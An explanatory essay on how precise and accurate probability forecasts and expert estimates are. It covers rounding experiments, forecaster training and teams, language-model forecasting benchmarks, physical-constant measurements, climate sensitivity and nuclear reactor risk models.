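Overprecision probably explains this. If someone gives a 1% chance to events that happen 8% of the time, rounding those forecasts to 7% removes nearly all of the avoidable error. Rounding crudely corrects for overconfidence, so well-calibrated forecasters don't need it.

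Many published probabilities of an AI catastrophe fall in the lowest of seven equal bins. Rounding to those bins would turn both the expert panel's 5% by 2100 and the superforecasters' 0.1% by 2030 into 7%. The tournament results suggest that this would lose information if the forecasters were as good on AI as superforecasters were on world politics. But the tournament can't show whether anyone can distinguish 0.1% from 0.3%, because among 380 questions we would expect about one event if each had a true chance of 0.3%, and most likely none if each had a true chance of 0.1%.

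### Steps finer than seven bins

Friedman and colleagues also increased the number of bins for each question until the median loss from rounding was no longer statistically significant. The average question needed 6.1 bins, and 42% of questions needed more than seven.

They repeated this for each person. The average superforecaster needed 11.3 bins, or steps of about nine percentage points. Using a statistical model, they estimated that an ordinary forecaster with an average score needed about 3.6 bins.

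The threshold is the point where the data can no longer show a loss, so superforecasters who round to the nearest nine points may still lose accuracy by an amount too small to detect. People who answered more questions had higher thresholds, but Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this may be simply because more forecasts make small losses easier to detect.

For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, rounding should reduce accuracy only slightly. Rounding a forecast to a distance d from the true probability adds d² to the expected Brier score. If the forecasts are spread evenly across a bin of width w, the average of d² is w²/12.

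| Size of step | Average increase in Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 0.000008 |
| 5 points | 0.0002 |
| 10 points | 0.0008 |
| 14.3 points (7 bins) | 0.0017 |
| 33.3 points (3 bins) | 0.0093 |
| 50 points (2 bins) | 0.0208 |

Halving the step cuts the loss to a quarter, so the benefit of finer steps shrinks quickly. The actual losses were somewhat larger than these, probably because so many forecasts lay close to 0% or 100%, at the far edges of the outer bins.

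Using whole percentages instead of steps of five points could improve the score by only about 0.0002. If forecasts were spread evenly over the scale, one forecaster would have to answer roughly 13,000 independent questions before that improvement exceeded two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance. A tournament with 380 questions has little chance of detecting it in one person's record. The improvement is also too small to matter for most purposes, though when a risk is near zero, a change of one percentage point can be proportionally large.

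Intermediate values can be useful even to someone who cannot make fine distinctions. Suppose a forecaster can only sort events into those with a 10% chance and those with a 20% chance, and thinks a particular event has a 60% chance of belonging to the first group. The best forecast is then 14%, which has an expected avoidable error of 0.0024, compared with 0.0040 if the forecaster rounds to 10%. The 4 in "14%" reflects the chance that the event belongs to the second group, even though the forecaster may not be able to tell 14% events from 13% events.

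### Careful forecasters and fine numbers

Forecasters in the tournament chose how finely to state their forecasts. About 49% of the forecasts were multiples of ten percentage points, and another 25% were multiples of five. Friedman and colleagues' results show how much information rounding removes from existing forecasts. Because they did not randomly assign people to different response scales, the results do not show that asking someone for a finer number makes the forecast more accurate.

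People who have to choose between "likely" and "unlikely" may think less hard about the question, in which case a coarse scale loses more accuracy than the rounding test suggests. Or people who have to give a whole percentage may add an arbitrary digit. Friedman and colleagues argue that randomly assigning some people to verbal scales would create a new problem, since nobody can say whether "high confidence" means 70% or 90%. A numerical scale with only seven permitted values would avoid this, so an experiment seems feasible.

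The loss also depends on how the reader interprets a coarse forecast. Friedman and colleagues assumed that the reader takes the middle of the bin. A reader who knows that most "remote" forecasts are close to zero can make a more accurate guess. In the 2015 draft, replacing each midpoint with the average of the forecasts in the bin reduced the losses for most groups, but the losses remained statistically significant.

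Finer probabilities may still be a sign of a good forecaster. Someone who has studied a question closely may have a reason to say 37% rather than 40%, while someone who has barely looked at it may settle for a round number.

In that case, the accuracy comes from the research, not the extra digit. A stock analyst who would have forecast earnings of $1.50 a share gains no accuracy by writing $1.52 instead without learning something new about the company.

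The tournament data support the same conclusion. Friedman and colleagues tested which characteristics predicted how many bins a person's forecasts could support. The share of forecasts that were not multiples of ten did not predict this number once they accounted for the person's accuracy, and neither did education or numeracy. Accuracy did predict it, as did working in a team and an hour of training in probability.

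A record full of forecasts like 37% and 62% may be a sign that someone has taken care, but it is weak evidence, and anyone can imitate it. The scores of past forecasts, when available, are much better evidence.

### Adding noise instead of rounding

In *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, the blogger niplav (2023) argues that rounding is a poor way to measure how much precision a set of forecasts supports. Rounding can improve a score by luck, for example by moving a 75% forecast up to 77% for an event that then happens. As niplav accepts, these accidents mostly cancel out in large datasets, but they make the results for small ones erratic.

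niplav also objects to measuring precision in percentage points. Going from 51% to 54.9% multiplies the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by only about 1.2. Going from 96% to 99.9% is the same distance in percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by about 40. It therefore makes sense to work with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, on which a given distance always means the same change in the odds.

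The proposed test converts each forecast to log-odds, adds random noise that is as likely to be positive as negative, converts the result back to a probability and calculates its logarithmic score. niplav then widens the range of the noise until the average score has changed by 0.01. If a little noise is enough, the original forecasts were supposedly very precise.

The resulting width was 1.19 for Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and 1.32 for PredictionBook, a site where people record their own predictions. It was 1.28 for the Good Judgment Project's prediction markets and 1.50 for its surveys. niplav describes the forecasts from these sources as similarly precise, with Metaculus slightly ahead, but admits that the 0.01 cut-off is probably arbitrary.

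A more serious problem is that the test's result does not depend on whether the forecasts were accurate. Suppose a forecast is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and noise either doubles or halves the odds, giving 88.9% or 66.7%. If the event happens, the original logarithmic score is 0.223 and the average noisy score is 0.262. If it does not happen, the scores are 1.609 and 1.648. In both cases, noise worsens the score by just under 0.04.

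This is true of any noise that averages zero on the log-odds scale. The expected change in the logarithmic score depends only on the stated probabilities, and it is smaller for forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. A skilled forecaster and someone typing numbers at random would get the same expected change if they stated the same probabilities. The differences between the four sources therefore reflect how extreme their forecasts were and don't measure how much information the last digit contained.

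Despite its faults, rounding is the better test of whether finer probabilities are more accurate. It removes detail that is already in the forecast, and whether the score then gets worse depends on what actually happened.

### Forecasts many years ahead

Friedman and colleagues checked whether easy late forecasts explained their results from the Good Judgment Project data. They excluded 109,240 forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% that people made in the last two weeks before a question closed, and divided the rest into three groups by time horizon. The losses from rounding were generally similar across all three. But people made the forecasts in the full data an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results are only weak evidence about forecasts for 2050 or 2100.

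There is much less evidence about long-range forecasts. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, one difficulty is that vague wording can make it impossible to judge whether an old forecast was right.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) used better data. Philip Tetlock had asked specialists and other well-educated people, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997, for forecasts covering the next five, 10 and 25 years. Both groups judged how likely each country on a list of plausible candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged whether various national borders would change. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

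Experts on nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 on the nuclear questions, compared with 0.057 for the others. On the border questions, experts scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise did not help there.

Errors grew over longer forecast periods. The proliferation experts' Brier score rose from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25 years, and scores on the border questions worsened about two and a half times as fast. Part of this increase arose because more events have time to happen over a longer period. About 2% of the events in the nuclear questions had happened after five years, and 12% had happened after 25.

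Someone who knew these frequencies in advance and forecast them for every country would have scored about 0.023 at five years and 0.105 at 25 years. The experts scored about the same at five years and had half the error of that forecast at 25. Measured this way, their advantage over the base rate grew with time, even though their score got worse.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, supports this using AUC, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a random event that happened than to a random one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the 25-year nuclear questions, specialists reached 0.97 and other forecasters 0.89. The follow-up attributes such high values to a mix of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

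Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects that forecasters had some chance of predicting. Of the countries on the nuclear list, only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. We cannot judge from a handful of events in one period of history how well experts generally predict 25 years ahead, especially on subjects that change quickly.

These forecasters were accurate even though their scale had steps of ten percentage points. They spent about a minute on each country. Some complained that the scale was too coarse for unlikely events, and Tetlock told them to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero.

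This had little effect on the Brier scores, since rounding 3% down to zero changes the expected score by less than 0.001, but it could seriously mislead a reader who took the zeros literally. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to 4.9% over five years, 9.6% over 10 and 22% over 25. On Tetlock's scale these become 0%, 10% and 20%, so that reader would conclude there is no danger for five years. Tetlock and colleagues now recommend a continuous scale.

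In 1997 they also asked how likely it was that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat. For the next 25 years, the proliferation experts gave an average probability of 11%, and the others gave 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had. For the century up to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record hardly changes the estimate.

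## Experiments: does more information or effort improve a forecast?

Good forecasters may be accurate because they do extra research, because they are talented, or both, and we can't determine from tournament records alone how much the research contributed. We can test this with experiments, because the experimenter decides how much information people receive.

### Confidence and accuracy

In 1965, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published one of the first such experiments, *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*. He gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, the life story of a young man in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and stated how confident they were. Each question had five options, so guessing would have got about 20% right.

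Slovic's 1973 talk to investment researchers, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, described an experiment with eight expert horse-race handicappers. Each picked the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts he would most like to have from a list of 88 about a horse's past performance. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence gives examples such as the jockey's record and the number of days since the horse's last race. The handicappers then ranked the top five horses in each of 40 past races at all four levels of information, without knowing which races they were.

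*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies. In one, people who knew college football well predicted the winners of games from statistics, without being given the teams' names. They started with six statistics and received six more at each of four further stages. The table's percentages for this study come from The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). Slovic's results come from a passage of his talk reproduced in Big Al's blog post *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020).

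| Study | Information | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskamp | One to four instalments | 26% → 28% | 33% → 53% |
| Slovic | 5 to 40 facts per horse | No overall change | Rose for all eight handicappers |
| Tsai and colleagues | 6 to 30 statistics | 63% → 67% | 68% → 79% |

The football experts got slightly better at picking winners, but their confidence rose almost three times as much as their accuracy. If each expert had stated the average confidence for every game, their expected Brier score would have been 0.2356 with six statistics and 0.2355 with 30, because the added overconfidence would have almost exactly cancelled the gain in accuracy. If they had instead stated 67%, their actual accuracy with 30 statistics, the score would have improved to 0.221. By the same calculation, Oskamp's judges' scores for predicting whether their own answers were right would have worsened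 from 0.197 to 0.264 as they received more information.

Although average accuracy stayed flat in Slovic's experiment, two of the handicappers became more accurate with more information, three became less accurate and three stayed about the same. They also ranked races a second time, and the more facts they had, the more their second ranking differed from the first. Each man had started by picking the five facts he considered most useful, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of good information. It shows that these experts gained no accuracy, on average, from facts they considered less useful.

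Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't account for their limited ability to use additional information. In his post for The Health Care Blog, the psychologist Art Markman adds that a larger set of ambiguous facts makes it easier for people to find some that support what they already think.

Extra information can even make forecasts worse. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) describes a betting experiment in which sports fans earned less money when they knew the teams' names, yet still believed the names helped them.

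Over three years of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, however, thousands of people became more accurate as news came in, and their confidence rose at about the same rate. They were overconfident by only about 3% on average. These forecasters could look for any information they wanted, and the news sometimes made the answer nearly certain, whereas the people in the laboratory mostly got more of the same kind of data. *The role of actively open-minded thinking* (2013) also finds that people who gathered more information performed better. But they chose how much to gather, so differences between the people may partly explain the result.

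### How to measure overprecision

The football experts were overconfident about a yes-or-no question. For quantities, researchers usually measure overprecision by asking people for intervals, such as a range they are 90% sure contains the length of the Danube or the year of Newton's birth.

Ten questions are enough to reveal severe overprecision. A person with calibrated 90% intervals would capture the truth in seven or fewer of the ten about 7% of the time, but in five or fewer only about once in 600 tests. People in such experiments often capture only half. If the errors follow a normal distribution, someone whose 90% intervals are right half the time would need to make them about 2.4 times as wide to be right 90% of the time.

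Counting how many 90% ranges contain the true value can be gamed, because anyone can give nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one and look perfectly calibrated. The usual interval score is better because it also penalizes width. For a 90% interval, it is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval, and lower scores are better.

Suppose one estimate for a project is $80–120 million and another is $60–140 million. If the project costs $110 million, the narrow range scores 40 and the wide one 80, and lower scores are better. If it costs $130 million, the narrow range misses by $10 million and scores 40 + 20 × 10 = 240, while the wide one still scores 80. A narrow range therefore scores better on average only if it contains the actual cost often enough to offset the penalties for its misses.

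People sometimes widen their ranges as they learn more. In a 1986 experiment, people with more information about a set of quantities predicted them more accurately and gave wider 90% intervals, so their overprecision fell. Those with little information gave more extreme estimates and seemed more certain of them, perhaps because they had seen too few cases to realise how much the quantities varied.

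Overprecision is hard to reduce. One popular method is to have people assign a probability to every possible outcome before they state their confidence, which should remind them of the ways they could be wrong. Hu (2022) describes 10 studies in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences. The exercise usually made them more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed.

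### Training and teamwork

Some kinds of effort improve forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, whose data Friedman and colleagues used for their rounding tests, randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The training advised people to consider reference classes (sets of comparable past cases), average predictions from different sources and watch for biases such as overconfidence. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that this training, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6–11% in each of four years.

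That gain is modest, but much larger than any a forecaster could get by stating probabilities more precisely. For untrained individuals, an 8% improvement is about 0.015, roughly nine times what a perfectly calibrated forecaster loses by rounding to seven equal bins.

Even very short training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

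A more structured method does not always make forecasts more accurate, however. Intelligence agencies advise analysts to use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique in which they list the possible explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami) compared analysts who had just learned the technique with colleagues who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging how useful a piece of information was, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. Readers could easily trust these forecasts more anyway, because the technique takes time and produces a record that looks thorough.

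### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, tried to find out why the Good Judgment Project's interventions worked. Their model divides a forecaster's performance into bias, information and noise. Bias is a consistent tendency to put probabilities too high or too low. Information is the variation in forecasts that correlates with what happens, and noise is the variation that does not.

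They illustrate this with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The expected Brier scores show how much each kind of error costs:

| What the forecaster knows or believes | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the rules | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Knows the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Knows the first toss, but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 0% or 60% | 0.13 |
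| Has seen an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |

The false belief about the coin is a bias, and here it adds very little error. The unrelated toss adds noise, and a forecaster who relies on it does worse than one who has seen nothing. Something similar may have happened to the handicappers, who changed their rankings more from one occasion to the next when they had more facts.

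Nobody can separate bias from noise in a single forecast, but the two have different effects over many questions. Bias moves the average forecast away from the frequency of the event, while noise scatters forecasts around the average without bringing them closer to the outcomes. Satopää and colleagues mainly analysed forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. They reworded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo.

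Ordinary forecasters tended to overestimate the chance of change. Untrained individuals had an estimated bias of 0.46 on the model's scale. With that bias, someone with no information about a particular question would give a 33% chance of change when the right figure is 19%. Training that warned people about biases lowered the estimate only to 0.45. Among trained people, working in a team lowered it from 0.42 to 0.31, though the margins of error overlap widely.

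The training still made forecasts more accurate, and Satopää and colleagues conclude that it did so mostly by reducing noise. Noise reduction also contributed most to the effect of teams and the advantage of superforecasters. Commoncog, a business blog, quotes Satopää's rule of thumb that lower noise accounts for about half of the overall improvement in accuracy, with less bias and more information accounting for the rest. *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary by Entropic Thoughts, describes the noise reduction as small for training and large for teams. Teams also gained information on short-term questions and reduced bias on long-term ones.

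The evidence is stronger for training and teams than for superforecasters, who were selected for past performance rather than randomly assigned. "Noise" in this model covers any random variation unrelated to the outcome, including careless answers and careful answers based on an irrelevant news story. The model can show that people became more consistent, but not which habit they changed.

If so much of the benefit comes from lower noise, averaging several people's forecasts is an easier way to get some of it. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, find that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information.

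How far averaging can go depends on whether people make the same mistakes. If the noise in one forecast adds an amount v to the expected Brier score, and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, then the average of n forecasts has a remaining noise cost of

v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

With v = 0.04, this gives:

| Forecasts in the average | Cost if errors are independent | Cost if the correlation is 0.5 |
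|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 16 | 0.0025 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.020 |

Adding forecasters keeps reducing the error of the average when their errors are independent, but when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the first four forecasters provide three-quarters of all the improvement that averaging can bring. Taking the median of a large expert panel on AI catastrophe has therefore probably removed most of the individual noise already. Doubling the panel would make the median more stable, but it would not correct for an assumption that most of the experts share.

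### Language models as forecasters

Researchers can easily run similar experiments on language models by giving a model the same question with and without news articles, or by asking it many times. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches for news, makes several forecasts and combines them. GPT-4 had a Brier score of about 0.21 without news articles. The full system scored about 0.18, and the human crowds on forecasting websites scored about 0.15. The system also used a specially trained version of GPT-4, so not all of the gain came from the news.

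Telling a model how to think has helped much less. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts, and most made almost no difference. Prompts that mentioned base rates helped slightly, while some that told the model to reason in Bayesian steps made its forecasts clearly worse. The structured technique used by the intelligence analysts had similar results.

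The formula for averaging also applies to repeated runs of one model. Averaging removes the random variation between runs, but the runs share the same training data and often the same search results, so the benefit should level off quickly. Combining different models should work better. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 questions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between it and a crowd of 925 people. With only 31 questions, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

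ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with people on questions whose answers are not yet known. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, where lower is better. It projected from the trend that models would catch up around the end of 2026, give or take about a year. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, a system from the company Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants. Models have improved considerably since then, so these results are a poor guide to the current gap.

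### What exact numbers do to readers

A forecast can also do harm if its form makes readers trust it too much. US intelligence agencies have long used this as an argument against numerical probabilities. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate explained that exact ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* on 407 national security officials, most of them senior military officers, and about 3,000 members of the public. In the first of two experiments, participants read about a proposed action, such as a mission to rescue hostages. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain place, while others read that there was a 65% chance they were there. All participants then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point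 scale.

People who saw numbers were less ready to act and more willing to wait, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers created false confidence. Among members of the public, numbers lowered support for action by 0.45 points on average. Among the 199 officials who read only the hostage scenario, support for action fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among the 208 officials who read three scenarios, support for action fell by only 0.10 points on average, which could easily have been due to chance.

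Numbers may have made people more cautious because they made the risk of failure harder to overlook. When General Stanley McChrystal asked for 40,000 more soldiers in Afghanistan in 2009, he told President Obama that this offered "the best prospect for success". That phrase could describe an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance. But part of the effect may have come from what people thought the words meant. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 75% will be less enthusiastic about 65%, whether or not the forecast looks rigorous.

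The experiment compared numbers with words, so it also gives no direct evidence on whether people would trust a precise number more than a round one, such as a 67% forecast over a 65% one, or a 2.4% risk of catastrophe over "about 2%".

In the second experiment, participants made their own estimates on 35 questions, most of them about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. As in the first experiment, some people used percentages and others used seven verbal categories. To score both groups fairly, Friedman and colleagues converted the answers to a common scale. People who used percentages were more overconfident, and the effect was strongest among those who were least accurate.

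One possible reason is that people who want to express slight doubt start at 100% and come down to 95% or 90%. If they choose "very likely" instead, the category goes down to 80%, which corrects some of their overconfidence. This fits the tournament data, in which rounding extreme probabilities slightly improved accuracy on a typical question.

Readers seem to be impressed by confidence. Ruscio (2000) writes that people often mistake it for a sign of accuracy, in themselves and in others, and cites research in which confident testimony influenced judges and juries more, whether or not it was valid. Overconfident clinicians are less likely to use decision aids or keep up with research, so they may miss evidence that would correct them.

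In *The Use of Precision of Software Development Effort Estimates to Communicate Uncertainty* (2016), the software researcher Magne Jørgensen found that the width of a range has a similar effect. Software professionals tended to see developers as more competent if they gave a very narrow range for the work a project would need, even when the professionals knew that the actual amount had fallen outside the range. Developers who gave an exact single figure that turned out wrong seemed less competent.

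This gives estimators a reason to be overprecise. A developer who honestly says that a job will take 400 to 1,600 hours may lose it to a rival who says 900 to 1,100. Software projects often overrun, so the rival's range will often be wrong, but the client won't find out until after signing the contract.

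## Scientific and engineering estimates studied for decades

Participants in most forecasting experiments spend minutes or hours on each question. Physicists have measured some constants of nature for more than a century, climate scientists have argued about one important number since the 1970s, and nuclear engineers build risk models with thousands of pages of documentation. If enough analysis could make estimates accurate and their error bars reliable, we would expect to see that in these fields.

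### Physical constants

Physicists usually report a measurement with a standard uncertainty, which is the typical size of the error. If errors follow a normal distribution, the true value lies within two standard uncertainties of the measurement about 95% of the time, and almost always within five.

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined historical measurements and recommended values of physical constants and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors, much as people do in psychological experiments. The blog Overcoming Bias gives some of their figures. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% had errors larger than their 98% intervals allowed, compared with the expected 2%. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share of misses ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

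Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, carried out a much larger test with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Suppose one laboratory reports 80 ± 3 and another reports 100 ± 4. The difference is 20 and the combined uncertainty is 5, so z, the difference divided by the combined uncertainty, is 4. If errors are normally distributed and of the stated size, z should exceed 5 in about one pair of measurements in 1.8 million.

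| Measurements | Pairs with z above 2 | Pairs with z above 5 | Value of z that covers 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected with normal errors | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Seven physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

Measurements of the constants, which include the speed of light and Newton's gravitational constant, did worse than those in ordinary particle physics, partly because Newton's constant is notoriously hard to measure. Repeated measurement alone doesn't seem to help, since quantities with ten or more measurements had large disagreements about as often as the rest.

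The laboratories in the last row did not know what answer to expect, but physicists usually do. Bailey found that physicists' results agree better when published close together in time. Expectations or shared methods probably make those results more alike, so the true errors may be even larger than they appear in the table.

Averaging readings, like averaging forecasts, reduces random error but not an error they all share. Suppose a single reading has a random error of 10 units and the instrument also reads 2 units too high. The average of 10,000 readings has a random error of 0.1. A physicist who doesn't know about the fault will report an uncertainty of ±0.1 and be wrong by about 20 times that amount.

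Similarly, for the first five years of the Large Electron–Positron collider near Geneva, nobody suspected that local trains were affecting measurements of the mass of the Z boson, a subatomic particle. Investigators then found that electric current was leaking from the railway lines and flowing through the accelerator's vacuum pipe. Other errors are simple blunders, as when one laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true value was about 31.

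Six leading national laboratories did much better when they compared standards for quantities such as length and mass. Bailey's fitted curve for them implies that z exceeds 5 in fewer than one pair in 1,000. But when the same laboratories did chemical analyses, such as measuring the mercury in salmon, their results disagreed by large amounts almost as often as those of other laboratories.

Decades of work improved the measurements. Stated uncertainties in nuclear and particle physics halve about every 15 years, and those for physical constants shrink twice as fast. Relative to the stated uncertainties, recent disagreements in nuclear and particle physics are about as large as older ones. The actual errors have therefore probably shrunk at a similar pace, but the error bars have remained too narrow.

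### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays at that level. In 1979 a panel of American scientists led by Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C most likely. They relied mainly on two climate models, which gave about 2°C and about 4°C, and added roughly half a degree at each end of that range.

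The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, still gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2001. It raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013, which left the range as wide as Charney's had been 34 years earlier, despite far more computing power.

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, ice melts and clouds change, and these feedbacks add further warming. If they supply a fraction f of the final warming, then

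climate sensitivity = 1.2°C / (1 − f)

When the feedback factor f is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, climate sensitivity is 2.4, 3.0 and 4.0°C. Raising f by 0.1 therefore changes the sensitivity more than lowering it by 0.1, which makes high values hard to exclude. Clouds contribute most of the uncertainty in f, and many of the processes that form them are too small for global models to simulate directly. Models still disagreed after computers improved, and the generation current in 2021 gave values from 1.8 to 5.6°C.

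That year the IPCC nevertheless narrowed its likely range to 2.5–4°C, which has at least a two-in-three chance of containing the true value. It drew heavily on a 2020 assessment by Steven Sherwood and colleagues, who combined three kinds of evidence: physical studies of the feedbacks, especially clouds; the warming since the 19th century; and the climates of the distant past. A sensitivity below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of the three, and the amount of cooling in the last ice age was strong evidence against values above 4.5°C. Researchers had also found that recent warming had made the sensitivity look low because parts of the Pacific and the Southern Ocean had warmed slowly, in a pattern that probably won't last.

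Averaging three independent estimates with equal margins of error reduces the margin by about 40%, which is a larger reduction than forty years of refining climate models produced.

The new range is half as wide as Charney's, but nobody can yet check its accuracy, because the Earth would take centuries to settle at its new temperature. Some specialists think it is too low. James Hansen, who built one of the two models Charney used, argued with colleagues in 2023 for about 4.8°C. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3°C, the same as Charney's, but four decades of research had greatly strengthened the evidence for it.

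### Fault trees and event trees

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to count at any one plant, so engineers calculate their frequency from the failure rates of the parts. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree traces the failure of one system back to the smaller failures that could cause it.

Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once every 20 years on average, or 0.05 times a year, and has two diesel generators as a backup. Each generator fails to start 1.2% of the time, has a fuel problem 0.5% of the time and overheats 0.3% of the time. Any of these faults is enough to stop it, so the engineer adds them and gets about 2%. The plant goes dark only if both generators fail, so here the engineer multiplies: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The last branch is whether the operators restore power before the reactor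 core overheats. If they fail 20% of the time, the frequency of core damage by this route is

0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.2 = 0.000004 a year

This is 1 in 250,000, but only if the two generators fail independently. The result changes a great deal if they don't:

| Assumption | Core damage per year |
|---|---|
| The generators fail independently | 1 in 250,000 |
| A shared fault, such as bad fuel, also stops both 0.1% of the time | 1 in 71,000 |
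| In addition, a flood once in 1,000 years cuts the outside power and ruins both generators | 1 in 4,700 |

In 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed disabled nearly all the plant's diesel generators.

Real models are far larger. The one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has 4,260 fault trees and 21,730 basic events, such as a valve sticking or an operator making a mistake (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018, *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*). Engineers take many component failure rates from long operating records, which researchers adapting these methods to AI mostly lack.

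The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first comprehensive analysis of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. Engineers had worried most about a large pipe suddenly breaking. The study found that a small break could matter more, and that human error and shared faults also deserved much more attention, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC report (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016). In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misunderstood the leak, and part of the core melted.

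The study's overall figure was less convincing than its warnings. It was about one core damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), but it left out earthquakes, as well as fires and floods inside the plant. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error.

More recent models of US plants also average about 1 in 20,000. Siu and colleagues call the agreement largely coincidental, because the newer figure includes hazards that the 1975 study omitted. The agreement is therefore poor evidence that the original estimate was right.

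### Calculated rates and actual accidents

In *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Plous quotes a Ukrainian energy minister who put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years" two months before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. If he meant a single reactor, the figure was less reassuring than it sounded, because 400 such reactors would average one meltdown every 25 years.

By 2018, the world's commercial reactors had operated for about 15,000 reactor-years, and five had suffered core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. That is a rate of 1 in 3,000 reactor-years, and Wheatley and colleagues give a 95% interval from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Calculated rates for individual US plants range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000.

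The table shows the chance of at least this many accidents if they happen independently at a constant rate. It gives the chance of at least five accidents and the chance of at least three, which counts the three Fukushima meltdowns as one accident because the same tsunami caused them all.

| True average rate per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 15,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more | Chance of five or more |
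|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.05% | under 0.0001% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.75 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 19% | 2% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 5 | 88% | 56% |

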